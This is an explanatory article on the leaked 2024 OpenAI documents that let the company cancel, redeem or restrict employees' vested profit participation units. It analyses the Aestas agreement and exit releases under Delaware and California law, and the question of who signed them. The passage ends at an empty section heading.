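# OpenAI's powers over vested employee equity in the documents leaked in May 2024

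## What did OpenAI employees own, and what did Vox publish?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Before it restructured in 2025, it gave employees a large part of their pay as profit participation units (PPUs, or units), which were claims on any future profits OpenAI made. In May 2024 the news site Vox published internal documents that let OpenAI cancel units employees had earned, buy them back without the holder's agreement, or stop holders from selling them. Within a week of Vox's first report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and the company promised to change its exit papers.

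### Equity in a private company

At a public company such as Google, equity means shares of stock, which employees can sell on the stock market. Employees of a private company have no such market, so, as Vox explained, they have to wait for an opportunity to sell, which may take years.

The equity first has to vest, meaning the employee earns it in instalments by staying in the job. Startup employees often expect to make most of their money from equity, and they tend to think of vested equity as salary already in the bank. Taking it back is called a clawback, and Vox described the idea as close to taboo in the technology industry.

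Holders of vested equity in a private company usually turn it into cash through a tender offer, a sale round in which they may sell some of it to the company or to buyers the company has approved. OpenAI had held three by June 2024, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024): in mid-2021, between April and June 2023, and from November 2023 to March 2024. Investors including Thrive Capital and SoftBank have bought from OpenAI employees in such rounds, CTech reports. In what was apparently the second round, investors bought at a valuation of about $27 billion, The Information reported at the time. By May 2024 the valuation was around $80 billion, and many early employees held units worth millions of dollars on paper.

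OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), or the Aestas agreement, governed the units. Section 7.2(a) barred any transfer without the company's consent, so employees could not sell freely. Some reasons for such a rule are ordinary. Section 7.1(c), for example, voids any transfer that would leave the company with more than 2,000 holders of record or make it a "publicly traded partnership" under the tax code. Private companies avoid these outcomes because they can bring public reporting duties or higher taxes.

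### Profit participation units

Raines explained in *OpenAI isn't selling equity* that a unit, unlike a share in a private company, entitled its holder to a percentage of OpenAI's future profits but to no stake in the company. Stockholders in an unprofitable company can still make money if another firm buys it or it lists on an exchange, but a unit holder would make money only if the company turned a profit or someone more optimistic bought the unit. When Raines wrote, OpenAI was reportedly on course to lose as much as $5 billion that year.

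A notice headed "IMPORTANT" on the cover of the Aestas agreement warns that OpenAI "may never make a profit" and has no obligation to make one. OpenAI could put all of its cash flow back into research and owe the holders nothing. The notice also places OpenAI's mission, developing safe artificial general intelligence for everyone's benefit, above any duty to generate profit.

The payout on each unit was also limited. In its answer to a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) described the interests of investors and employees as "capped", meaning that holders could collect returns up to a fixed point and anything beyond it went to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI did not give the figure there, but Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts the investors' cap at 100 times the value of what they originally held.

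The figure for employees is much less reliable. *OpenAI August 2025 Retention Bonus Structure*, a set of anonymous notes, repeats reports of a cap at ten times a unit's original value. Under that cap, a unit granted at $100 could never pay more than $1,000. The notes also list a two-year restriction on selling, even for vested units. If the two years ran from the grant date, an employee could have earned a quarter of the units after twelve months and still had to wait another year to sell any. Neither the tenfold cap nor the two-year restriction appears in the pages of the Aestas agreement that Vox published, so both are best treated as hearsay.

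Former employees told CNBC that each time they received units, they had to send the US Internal Revenue Service a document stating that the grant's fair market value was $0. That figure came from the units' tax treatment and later alarmed people. CNBC saw a copy of the document. It was probably an 83(b) election, in which an employee reports the value of property when receiving it instead of when it vests.

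A zero on that form is less suspicious than it looks, because units worked much like a "profits interest", a kind of pay that companies taxed as partnerships can offer. Raines quotes the equity-management firm Carta, which says these interests often carry a threshold set on the day of the grant. Holders share in the proceeds of a sale only if the company's value has passed that threshold. For example, a company worth $80 billion might grant units with a threshold of $80 billion. If it were sold that day for $80 billion, the units would collect nothing, so by that test they are worth $0. If it were sold two years later for $100 billion, the units would share in the $20 billion of growth.

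Buyers in a tender offer pay for the growth they expect, so a unit could legitimately be worth $0 on a tax form and still sell for a lot of money. OpenAI's actual thresholds, if it used them, are not public. Former employees began to worry about the $0 value in 2024, when they learned that the Aestas agreement let the company buy them out at "Fair Market Value". Some asked OpenAI whether that meant they could lose their units for nothing.

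### The companies between employees and the profits

Employees worked for one OpenAI company and held units in another, several steps away in the corporate structure. OpenAI confirmed most of the formation dates below in its answer to Musk.

| Company | Formed | Role in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc. | December 8, 2015 | The nonprofit at the top |
| OpenAI GP, LLC | September 19, 2018 | The nonprofit's instrument of control, and the Manager of Aestas |
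| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | September 19, 2018, as a limited partnership | The operating company, which employed the staff |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | December 28, 2022 | The capped-profit company, in which Microsoft had a stake |
| OpenAI Holdings, LLC | March 17, 2023 | A holding company for the nonprofit, investors and employees |
| Aestas, LLC | September 19, 2018 | Held the employees' claim on profits |
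| Aestas Management Company, LLC | February 10, 2023 | The company in which employees held their units |

Money and control took different routes through this structure. Any profit from the operating company would pass up to OpenAI Global, then to OpenAI Holdings, then to Aestas, LLC, and then through Aestas Management Company to the employees. Some of the evidence for the middle of that route dates from after 2023. Domdomegg pieced it together in *OpenAI corporate structure*, a chart on Wikimedia Commons, from Musk's original complaint and from disclosures that the companies made in court in November 2025. Those disclosures also place another company, OAI Corporation, between OpenAI Holdings and OpenAI Global. The general structure matches the one in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, which describes the arrangement just before the restructuring.

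The nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP, LLC, which controlled the for-profit business. OpenAI GP was also the Manager of Aestas, and Altman signed as OpenAI GP's chief executive. MergerLinks' *Aestas LLC*, an entry in a database of corporate deals, describes Aestas as an "employee equity-holding company", though OpenAI GP ran it, not the employees. Where the Aestas agreement leaves a decision to "the Company", in practice OpenAI most likely made that decision.

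Vox published part of the agreement for Aestas, LLC, but employees in 2024 held units in a different company, Aestas Management Company. The published clauses still reached individual employees indirectly, through what the agreement calls a "Look Through Basis". If an employee leaves, for example, section 7.3 treats Aestas Management Company as withdrawing from Aestas, LLC only for that employee's portion. Tender offers worked in a similar way, through "Corresponding Units" in Aestas Management Company that matched vested units in Aestas, LLC.

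The company names are also easy to confuse. In a separation letter to a departing employee, OpenAI (2024) gave the former names of Aestas, LLC as "Aestas LP or OpenAI Holdings, LP". The company was apparently called OpenAI Holdings, LP first and Aestas LP later. Domdomegg quotes an OpenAI email that uses the older name for Aestas Management Company instead. The letter's version fits the dates better, because Aestas Management Company did not exist until February 2023. OpenAI Holdings, LLC is separate from both companies and is a holding company formed in March 2023.

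### The vesting schedule

Section 7.5(b) of the Aestas agreement sets the standard vesting timetable. Nothing vests during the first year after a grant. On the first anniversary 25% vests, and the other 75% follows in equal monthly instalments over the next three years, or a little over 2% of the grant each month. An employee who left after eighteen months would therefore have earned 37.5% of the grant.

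Each later grant vested on its own schedule, so a long-serving employee could hold fully vested units from one year and unvested units from another. The company could also agree on a different schedule with any individual. If the company dissolved, all unvested units would vest for everyone who had not already left.

Employees lost their unvested units when they left, which is normal at startups, and the 2024 controversy concerned only vested units. OpenAI has since dropped the one-year wait for vesting to begin, according to *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025). The 2025 restructuring replaced the old profit interests with what OpenAI calls "traditional stock" in *Our structure*.

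### What Vox published, and when

Vox published its first report, by Kelsey Piper, on May 17, 2024, after several prominent OpenAI staff had resigned. It revealed that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign highly restrictive exit papers, and that those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Altman responded the next day that he had not known about the provision.

Vox published documents from the leak on Wednesday, May 22, in a second article that called this account into question. It had received hundreds of pages from former employees and reproduced only those it considered of public interest. On the afternoon of May 23, it updated the article to include three versions of the offboarding documents OpenAI gave departing employees.

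The older one is the Aestas agreement, dated April 10, 2023. It is a contract between the members of Aestas, LLC and its Manager, covering who may hold an interest, how interests vest and what happens when a member leaves. All three signatures on its last page are Altman's. He signed once for OpenAI GP as Manager and twice for the members, with OpenAI GP acting as their "attorney-in-fact", a party authorized to sign on someone else's behalf.

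The other is a separation letter from 2024 with a contract called a General Release attached. The employee's name and the exact dates are blank. In the letter, OpenAI confirms the employee's resignation, notes that units stop vesting on the last day of work, and declares the employee a "Withdrawn Member" of Aestas, the status of a holder who has left or been removed. In the General Release, a separate agreement with OpenAI OpCo, the employee gives up legal claims against OpenAI and, among other promises, agrees not to disparage it.

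Vox called the Aestas agreement "incorporation documents", a loose description that other outlets repeated. It is an operating agreement, the private contract that sets out how a limited liability company runs. A Delaware LLC is created by filing a short certificate with the state, which for Aestas, LLC happened in 2018. "Amended and restated" in the agreement's title means that it replaced an earlier version, so a clause in it could be older than April 2023.

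Vox also published only part of it: the cover, pages 45 to 53 and the signature page. Those pages contain the end of section 6, all of section 7 (on transfers and withdrawals) and only the heading of section 8. Three provisions in section 7 read "Intentionally Omitted" in the original, so Vox did not cut them. The first 44 pages, the sections on dissolution and indemnification, and Schedule A (the list of members) are missing. The separation letter also relies on each employee's Unit Grant Agreement and on a separate operating agreement for Aestas Management Company, but reproduces neither.

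The most serious gap in the published pages is the missing definitions. The company could remove a member for "Cause", among other grounds, but the pages do not explain what conduct would count. "Fair Market Value" is the price at which the company could buy out someone who had left. Without the definition, an outsider cannot tell whether that meant the price in the latest tender offer, an appraisal by the company, or something closer to the $0 on the tax forms.

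## How could OpenAI cancel or take back vested units?

The Aestas agreement gave OpenAI three ways to take vested units from people who had left. It could cancel the units of anyone who failed to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days. It could cancel the units of someone it had removed on certain grounds, whether or not that person signed. And it could buy out any former employee for cash whenever it chose.

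### What happened to units when someone left

Section 7.3(b) of OpenAI's agreement lists six grounds on which the company could make a member withdraw. Only three of them could also lead to cancellation of the member's units under section 7.5(d).

| Ground | What it covers | Cancellation under 7.5(d)? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither the member nor any "Family Affiliates" still work for OpenAI | No |
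| 2 | The company finds in good faith that full membership would be "materially adverse" to it or its affiliates, or "Cause" exists | Yes |
| 3 | The member used or disclosed information in breach of section 6.9 | No |
| 4 | Membership would break the law or bring heavy legal, tax or regulatory burdens | No |
| 5 | The member joined in breach of the transfer rules, or broke certain formal assurances | Yes |
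| 6 | More than ten people share the economic interest in the member's stake, unless the company agreed to more | Yes |

An ordinary resignation falls under ground 1. Only ground 4 requires the company to consult the member first and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem, though the company need not allow more than 30 days. It doesn't have to do either for a member whose presence it finds "materially adverse".

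Under section 7.4, anyone who withdraws becomes an Assignee, a holder who keeps the economic rights in the units but loses the vote and the right to see the company's books. At most once a year, an Assignee can pay an independent accounting firm to check whether all the distributions due have arrived, but the firm may tell the Assignee only whether they have. Withdrawing doesn't trigger a payout. The holder keeps the vested units and receives money for them only when the company distributes profits or the holder finds a permitted way to sell.

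### The 60-day release

Section 7.5(c) gives a former employee 60 days after withdrawing to sign a general release of claims and deliver it to the company. Otherwise the person's units "shall be cancelled and reduced to zero". The clause does not mention vested units specifically, but they are the only units it can affect, because unvested units are already gone by then under section 7.5(a). If an employee dies, the estate has the same 60 days to sign.

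The cancellation takes effect from the day the person left, and they must return any distributions they are no longer entitled to as a result. The natural reading is that OpenAI could reclaim distributions made after that day, but not earlier ones. OpenAI was losing money in 2024, so there was probably little to return. The terms are still harsh, because the former employee must cover any fall in the value of distributed property. If property worth $10,000 when distributed had fallen to $4,000, they would have to return it and pay $6,000 in cash.

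The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which gave OpenAI a lot of control over the wording. But Section 7.5(c) sets some limits, describing a release of claims against Aestas, LLC and its other members, about Aestas's affairs, up to the date of withdrawal. The release could not take away a former employee's right to indemnification, or to distributions that Aestas had failed to make through gross negligence or willful misconduct. Section 7.5(c) doesn't mention criticism of OpenAI, but the release that OpenAI offered did.

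### Removal, and whether Vox read the clause correctly

Signing did not protect a member from section 7.5(d). If the company had removed a member under ground 2, 5 or 6, it could cancel all of that person's units at its "sole and absolute discretion". It could also backdate the cancellation to the conduct that led to the removal, possibly long before the person left, and reclaim distributions from that point on.

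Clause 7.5(d) omits ground 1, losing a job, although Vox reported that the clause let OpenAI reduce the vested equity of "any employee who is terminated by the company" to zero. The clause also omits ground 3, so OpenAI could expel someone for leaking confidential information without automatically gaining the power to cancel their units.

Ground 2 removes much of that protection because it requires no misconduct. OpenAI GP, as the Manager, would decide for itself whether a person's membership was bad for Aestas or any of its affiliates, which presumably include the rest of OpenAI. A public critic or someone leaving for a competitor might qualify. "Cause" is an alternative basis, but its definition is not public. Vox's description is too narrow in one respect, because ground 2 is not limited to people OpenAI fired and could also cover someone about to resign.

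One limit is that the finding has to be in good faith, so a pretext would not be enough. Section 7.5(d) also refers to an "action or omission" by the member, which suggests the person must have done, or failed to do, something to justify the removal. Timing probably matters too, because Section 7.3(b) is about removing a *member*, and someone who has already withdrawn under ground 1 is no longer a member. A person who left on ordinary terms and criticised OpenAI two years later therefore seems safer from 7.5(d) than someone still in the process of leaving, unless the unpublished pages provide otherwise. Vox's broader phrase, "near-arbitrary authority", fairly describes ground 2 and 7.5(d) together, but Vox misreads the text in its sentence about terminated employees.

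### An invented example

Suppose OpenAI grants an employee 4,800 units and the employee leaves after 30 months. A quarter of the grant, 1,200 units, vests at the end of the first year. Another 100 vest in each of the next 18 months, which makes 3,000 vested units, or 62.5% of the grant. The other 1,800 lapse when the employee leaves. If each unit is worth $200, the vested units are worth $600,000 on paper.

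| What happens next | Units left | Result for the employee |
|---|---|---|
| The employee signs an acceptable release within 60 days | 3,000 | $600,000 on paper, but no cash until a sale or distribution |
| The employee does not sign within 60 days | 0 | $0 |
| OpenAI removes the employee under 7.3(b)(2) and uses 7.5(d) | 0 | $0, even with a signed release |
| OpenAI redeems the units at $200 each | 0 | $600,000 in cash, before tax |

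In the third row, if OpenAI removes the employee but chooses not to use 7.5(d), the employee can still keep the 3,000 units by signing the release. In the fourth row, the employee loses any future growth in the units' value. If the units later reached $500 each, the forced sale would have cost the employee $900,000.

### Redemption and the fear of a $0 price

Section 7.8(g) let the company redeem an Assignee's interest, meaning buy it without the holder's agreement, or cause its sale, for cash equal to its "Fair Market Value". OpenAI could do this at any time, without a finding of harm. Everyone who left became an Assignee, so the clause covered every former employee who still held units, including those who had signed everything OpenAI asked them to.

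In late May 2024, a former employee emailed OpenAI to ask whether it would ever force people to sell at fair market value. The person had received no answer when CNBC reported on the exchange in June. Others feared being forced to sell for $0, the value on their tax forms.

The strongest argument against this fear is that the tax form gave the units' value on the day of the grant, while section 7.8(g) appears to require their value on the day of the buyout. OpenAI's valuation roughly tripled in the year to spring 2024, so units granted before the rise would have had a claim on part of the growth, even if they carried thresholds.

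A flat or falling valuation would be more dangerous. Suppose "Fair Market Value" meant what a unit would pay if someone bought the whole company that day. A unit would then be worth $0 whenever OpenAI's value was no higher than when the unit was granted, even if investors would have paid for its prospects. Nothing vests for the first year on the standard schedule, so a departing employee's vested units could be worth $0 only if OpenAI's value had not risen at least a year after the grant. In 2024 a price of exactly $0 was unlikely, but a price well below what investors were paying was a more realistic worry, because the definition of "Fair Market Value", which could rule that out, is not public.

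OpenAI told CNBC that it had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity or required a repurchase at $0. This statement did not rule out repurchases at other prices. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reports that later in June, in a document shared through its equity software, OpenAI promised not to use any clause that let it buy people out at fair market value against their will, and to revise the documents to match.

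Altman addressed cancellation on May 18, saying that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Taken literally, his promise about the future covers section 7.5(c) but not 7.5(d). A few days later, the company made a broader statement to Vox, saying that it had not taken away vested equity and never would, "even when people didn't sign the departure documents".

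Neither Vox nor CNBC reported that OpenAI had cancelled anyone's vested units. But section 7.5(c) applies automatically, so if some people never signed and still kept their units, OpenAI was choosing not to apply its own contract, and those people depended on it continuing to make that choice. A promise not to use the power gives employees some protection, but less than removing the power from the agreement would.

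### Would a court have upheld the forfeitures?

Aestas, LLC is a Delaware company, and Delaware courts are unusually willing to enforce contracts as written. The closest precedent involves Brad Ainslie, a partner who left the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald in 2011. The partnership agreement let the firm withhold a departing partner's money until the partner signed a release "in a form and substance satisfactory" to its managing partner, which is nearly the wording of 7.5(c). Ainslie was in a legal fight with the firm's Hong Kong affiliate and refused to sign. In a January 2023 opinion, available on the Delaware Courts website, the Court of Chancery, the state's main business court, ruled for the firm on this point.

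That ruling helps OpenAI less than it seems to. Ainslie offered no legal support for his position, the court addressed it briefly, and he did not appeal that part of the ruling. Cantor Fitzgerald had also only withheld a payment, and the court declined to decide whether Ainslie could still collect it by signing late. By contrast, 7.5(c) cancels the units once the deadline passes.

The Delaware Supreme Court considered another question in the case, which was whether the firm could withhold money from six former partners because they had joined competitors. The amounts ranged from just under $100,000 to more than $5 million. The lower court had found the terms unreasonable. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (Traynor, 2024), concluding that judges should hold sophisticated parties to such terms "absent unconscionability, bad faith, or other extraordinary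 circumstances". The court relied partly on Delaware's partnership statute, whose stated policy is to give "maximum effect" to freedom of contract. The state's LLC statute has the same policy.

That December the court extended the rule beyond wealthy partners. In *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge*, Seitz (2024) considered a plant manager at a car-parts company who earned $109,000 a year. Rutledge had resigned and joined a competitor, and the company wanted back the proceeds of eight years of stock awards, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The stock had long since vested, and Rutledge had sold it. The court held that it made no difference that the company was reclaiming old benefits instead of withholding future ones.

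The opinion left room for an exception where a clawback is so long and so ruinous that an "unsophisticated party" has no real choice. When the case returned to the federal appeals court, the judges read that exception as covering only the most extraordinary circumstances, according to the law firm Ogletree.

A third case comes closer to section 7.5(d). North American Fire fired an employee named Doorly for cause, which wiped out both vested and unvested units, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Doorly argued that a promise not to compete was no longer binding, because the units were all the company had given in return for it. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this argument in February 2026. Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Automatic Forfeiture Provision Does Not Invalidate Contract* that the court judged the exchange by what each side gave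 when they made the contract. The court did not rule on whether the forfeiture itself was fair. Still, on this reasoning OpenAI might have been able to cancel someone's units and enforce the promises that person had made in return for them.

Former employees would have had some arguments against applying the two 2024 decisions to them. Those decisions concern people who resigned and went to a competitor, and they treat the loss of money as a consequence of that free choice. People whom OpenAI fired made no such choice, nor did the estates of people who died. Rutledge and the Cantor Fitzgerald partners also signed their agreements themselves, whereas OpenAI GP signed the Aestas agreement on the members' behalf. Employees may have authorised this when they accepted their units, in which case a court would probably hold them to the agreement, but it is a weaker example of a bargain between sophisticated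 parties.

They could also have challenged the terms OpenAI put in the release. Delaware law limits when a company can add a release requirement. In *Chertok v. OnSolve*, Vice Chancellor Fioravanti found that a corporation had breached its certificate of incorporation by making stockholders sign a release before it paid them for their shares in a merger. OpenAI had a stronger position because its agreement already required a release, but the agreement required only a release of claims.

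A lawyer made a related argument in *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, while acknowledging that they were not licensed in California or Delaware and had not seen the contracts. A general release normally means giving up the right to sue over past events. The lawyer argued that because vested units already belong to the employee, OpenAI could not add a lifetime ban on criticism without offering something new in return. The lawyer conceded that a contract might define "general release" more broadly. OpenAI could cite its right to a release in an "acceptable" form, but based on the published text, the former employees probably had the stronger argument.

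California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, gives employees more protection. Section 206.5 of the state's Labor Code bars an employer from making workers release their claims to wages due unless it has already paid those wages, and a release that breaks this rule is void. It is unclear whether vested units count as wages due. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court let a company keep restricted stock that an employee had forfeited by resigning early, because the employee had not yet earned it. OpenAI's former staff could reply that vested units are earned by definition. OpenAI could argue that under the Aestas agreement nobody had fully earned a unit until they signed the release.

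Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity is "egregious and unusual". Her comment is a judgement of employer behaviour and does not settle whether the clause was legal. Doug Brayley of the law firm Ropes & Gray told CNBC that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over repurchases of their equity. This is compatible with Benton-Hayes's view, since he was talking about buying equity back rather than taking it.

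Much would depend on which state's law a court applied, and the published pages of the Aestas agreement include no choice-of-law clause. In Rutledge's case, the federal courts applied Illinois law to the separate non-compete agreements and refused to enforce them, but applied Delaware law to the stock awards. A court could likewise have applied Delaware law to the Aestas agreement and California law to an employee's release with OpenAI OpCo.

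## How were departing employees pressed to sign, and who approved the papers?

The separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested units, but the General Release that OpenAI wanted them to sign expired after seven days.

### The two deadlines

In the letter, OpenAI told departing staff to sign a release "within 60 days in order to retain such Units". The Aestas agreement has the same deadline, though the letter instead cites section 4 of the employee's Unit Grant Agreement. Paragraph 24 of the General Release sets the shorter deadline, making the form "null and void" unless the employee signs within seven days.

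Missing the seven-day deadline did not by itself cancel an employee's units. If an employee left on March 1, 2024 and received the form that day, the form lapsed on March 8, but the employee had until April 30 to sign another release and keep the units. However, OpenAI decided which releases were acceptable, and the employee could not be sure of getting a new form.

In emails quoted by Vox, one employee asked for another week to review the papers, and a company representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks, and the company replied that not signing "could impact your equity", that this was true for everyone, and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". The contracts did contain the 60-day rule, but the seven-day limit appears only in the form that OpenAI had prepared, not in the letter or the published pages of the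 Aestas agreement.

The short deadline was also less final than OpenAI implied in its emails. After one former employee refused the first set of papers and looked for a lawyer, OpenAI sent him a new set, this time threatening to exclude him from future sales of units. Vox reported that most people gave in before that point.

Not everyone who signed felt threatened. One former employee, who later worked at the AI testing organization METR, described signing in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post that tried to list everyone the agreements might still bind. They wrote that the risk to their equity had probably never occurred to them. They cared more about being known for keeping promises, and assumed the contract did not cover reasonable, factual criticism.

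### What the General Release required

| Paragraph | What it provides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee keeps the units that vested by the last day of work | OpenAI offers no other payment |
| 6 | The employee gives up legal claims up to the date of the agreement, including wage, discrimination and whistleblowing claims | Claims that the law does not let people waive |
| 10 | The employee keeps the terms secret "now and forever" | Lawyers, tax advisers, accountants and immediate family; legal duties; most disclosures about sexual harassment |
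| 11 | OpenAI can recover damages, legal fees and the units if the employee breaks the agreement | OpenAI has to establish the breach |
| 14 | The employee makes no disparaging statements about OpenAI and does not interfere with its business relationships | Only statements "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation"; protected legal rights |

Paragraph 14 has no end date and no exception for true statements. It also covers statements about OpenAI's officers, employees and equity holders. A former researcher who publicly called an OpenAI executive reckless might have broken it, even years later.

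Employees who had not signed after 60 days could lose their units, and under Paragraph 11 those who had signed could still lose them if they breached the agreement at any later time. Paragraph 10 barred people who had promised not to criticise OpenAI from telling anyone outside a small group about the promise, which kept the arrangement hidden. If an employee told their spouse and the spouse told a friend, the employee was liable.

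The scope of paragraph 14 is disputed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* interpreted its ban on interference as covering almost anything that might hurt the company's business. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had been under one of these agreements, replied that the ban was meant to stop people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships. Hilton's reading seems more natural, because the sentence containing the ban lists relationships with staff, suppliers and investors. The distinction makes little difference to a critic, though, because the next sentence separately bans disparagement.

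### Could OpenAI demand more than a release of claims?

The Aestas agreement required only a release of claims, so employees could object that the promises of silence and secrecy went beyond it. In *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a lawyer who had not seen the contracts took the view that such terms needed something new in return, such as a promise by OpenAI not to disparage the employee. The standard General Release contains no such promise, and the employee receives only the vested units.

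The published pages of OpenAI's Aestas agreement also give little support for the broader reading of "general release" that the lawyer had conceded was possible. The agreement capitalises its defined terms, such as "Withdrawn Member", but not "general release of claims". The unpublished Unit Grant Agreements could still define the phrase more broadly.

Section 7.5(c) also bars OpenAI from requiring a release that diminishes a former employee's rights over "actions or omissions" that occur after they leave. The General Release seems to break this limit because it covers conduct up to the date of the agreement. Someone who left on March 1 and signed on March 8 would give up claims about that week too. The ban on disparagement goes much further and would cover criticism of a product OpenAI released ten years later. OpenAI could answer that the limit protects the right to sue over later conduct,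 not the right to comment on it.

A commenter online suggested at the time that departing employees could get around this by having their own lawyer draft a plain release of claims and delivering it within the 60 days. Section 7.5(c) doesn't rule this out, because it requires the former employee to sign and deliver a release but doesn't specify who must write it. However, the release must be "acceptable to the Company", and OpenAI told employees in the separation letter that it would provide the agreement.

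OpenAI's right to refuse a release probably had limits. The clause does not give the company the "sole and absolute discretion" that other clauses in section 7 do, and Delaware law implies a duty of good faith in every LLC agreement. Rejecting a complete release of claims only because it lacked a ban on criticism would have been hard to defend. But an employee whose release OpenAI rejected on day 59 would have had one day to sign the company's version or go to court over units that might be worth millions. Sending a lawyer's draft early would have strengthened a later lawsuit, but it was not a safe way to keep the units.

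### Was seven days long enough?

Section 12964.5 of California's Government Code requires an employer offering a separation agreement to tell the employee about the right to consult a lawyer and to allow a reasonable time to do so, at least five business days. OpenAI's form allowed seven calendar days, which normally include exactly five business days, so it just met the minimum. It would have fallen short if the period included a public holiday. Someone who received the form on Friday, February 16, 2024, just before Presidents' Day, would have had only four business days by the following Friday.

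Five days is also the minimum, so an employee with millions of dollars at stake could argue that a reasonable period was longer, especially if they had asked for more time to find a lawyer.

The form has a more serious problem under the same section of the code. A non-disparagement clause that limits what employees may disclose about workplace conditions must include wording that preserves their right to discuss unlawful acts at work. The General Release has exceptions for sexual harassment and "protected rights", but no general statement of this kind. OpenAI could argue that these exceptions have the same effect, but employees reading them would not learn that they could speak publicly about, for example, fraud.

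The federal Older Workers Benefit Protection Act requires employers to give employees aged 40 and over at least 21 days to consider waiving age discrimination claims, or 45 days in a group layoff, and another seven days to revoke the waiver after signing. The General Release waives age claims but gives employees only seven days to consider it and no time to revoke it. Paragraph 2 mentions "non-revocation", which suggests that OpenAI adapted a form that once had a revocation period.

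The Act also requires the employer to give something beyond what the employee is already owed. Vested units would not meet that test if employees had fully earned them before signing, a question that also arises under California wage law. But the deadline alone would probably have invalidated the waiver. In *Oubre v. Entergy Operations* (1998), the US Supreme Court let an employee bring an age claim despite signing a release, because her employer had given her only 14 days to consider it and no time to revoke it. The ruling covered only age claims, so an older OpenAI employee could not have used it to escape the non-disparagement clause.

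### Whose names were on the papers?

| Document | Who signed for OpenAI | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Aestas agreement, April 2023 | Sam Altman, three times | Chief executive of OpenAI GP, acting as Manager and as attorney-in-fact for the members |
| Separation letter, 2024 | Diane Yoon | Vice president of people |
| Separation letter, 2024 | Jason Kwon | General counsel, acknowledging the letter for OpenAI GP |
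| General Release, 2024 | Brad Lightcap | Chief operating officer of OpenAI OpCo |

The published release names Lightcap as the signatory, and Vox reported that he signed it.

In his May 18 apology on X, Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He added that a team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month, and invited former employees who were worried about old agreements to contact him. Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told staff in a message that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. He took the blame for how long it had taken to catch.

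Vox then published the signatures. Altman's signatures prove that he approved the Aestas agreement and bound OpenAI GP to it, but not that he read section 7.5(c), on page 51. Gizmodo went beyond this evidence when it concluded that the documents "suggest Altman did know". People who sign a contract are generally bound by it even if they did not read it.

Altman may have signed the Aestas agreement innocently. Lawyers had set up Aestas Management Company and OpenAI Holdings only weeks earlier, so the agreement may have reached him as one of many documents in a reorganisation. If Kwon's date is right, the provision was already about four years old. Altman's apology also referred to "exit docs", and the Aestas agreement is not one, so he could have signed it without knowing what staff were telling people who resigned.

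The documents make it harder to believe that Altman did not know about the clause, but they do not rule it out. He would have had to miss it in the Aestas agreement and also fail to learn how OpenAI was using it, even though the company routinely sent these papers to departing employees. If he knew that former employees were promising never to criticise OpenAI, he had reason to wonder what they were getting in return. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had entered the agreement without his knowledge and got no direct answer.

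The terms stayed out of the press for about five years, which weakens the argument by some of Altman's defenders that a shrewd executive would never have knowingly relied on terms so likely to leak.

The evidence against Kwon and Lightcap is stronger. Kwon's name is on a two-page letter that states the 60-day threat in plain English, and Lightcap's is on a contract whose first numbered paragraph offers vested units in exchange for signing. Some of that contract looks carelessly copied, since paragraph 11 refers to "non-competition" obligations "set forth in this Agreement" and the agreement contains none. But the reference to OpenAI's own units in paragraph 1 could not have been copied in by accident. Lightcap and Kwon could have signed such forms routinely without thinking about them, but they could hardly have read them without understanding the terms.

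The published letter lacks an exact date, so it does not show whether Kwon signed it before or after the team noticed the problem. But Vox's Kelsey Piper also showed exit papers with similar language dated April 29, 2024, apparently after the discovery Kwon described. In another account, the company said it had noticed the problem in February and began revising the papers in April. On either account, OpenAI kept using the old terms after it knew about them.

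### Later testimony

In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Goldman (2025) reports in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* that one of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the non-disparagement agreements. According to Futurism, Markov said that Altmanu​sed an all-staff meeting just before Vox published the documents to deny knowing about the clause.

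By then Markov worked for Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, but much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, and he told Goldman he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. His account is evidence that Altman made the denial to employees as well as on X. His conclusion that the denial was a lie seems to rest mainly on the signatures Vox had already published. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions.

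Before Musk's lawsuit went to trial in spring 2026, the judge excluded as hearsay a former OpenAI executive's posts from May 17, 2024 about his reasons for leaving, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). When Altman testified in May, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. On May 18 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It did not decide anything about the exit papers or what Altman knew of them.

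### The May 2024 memo and its exception

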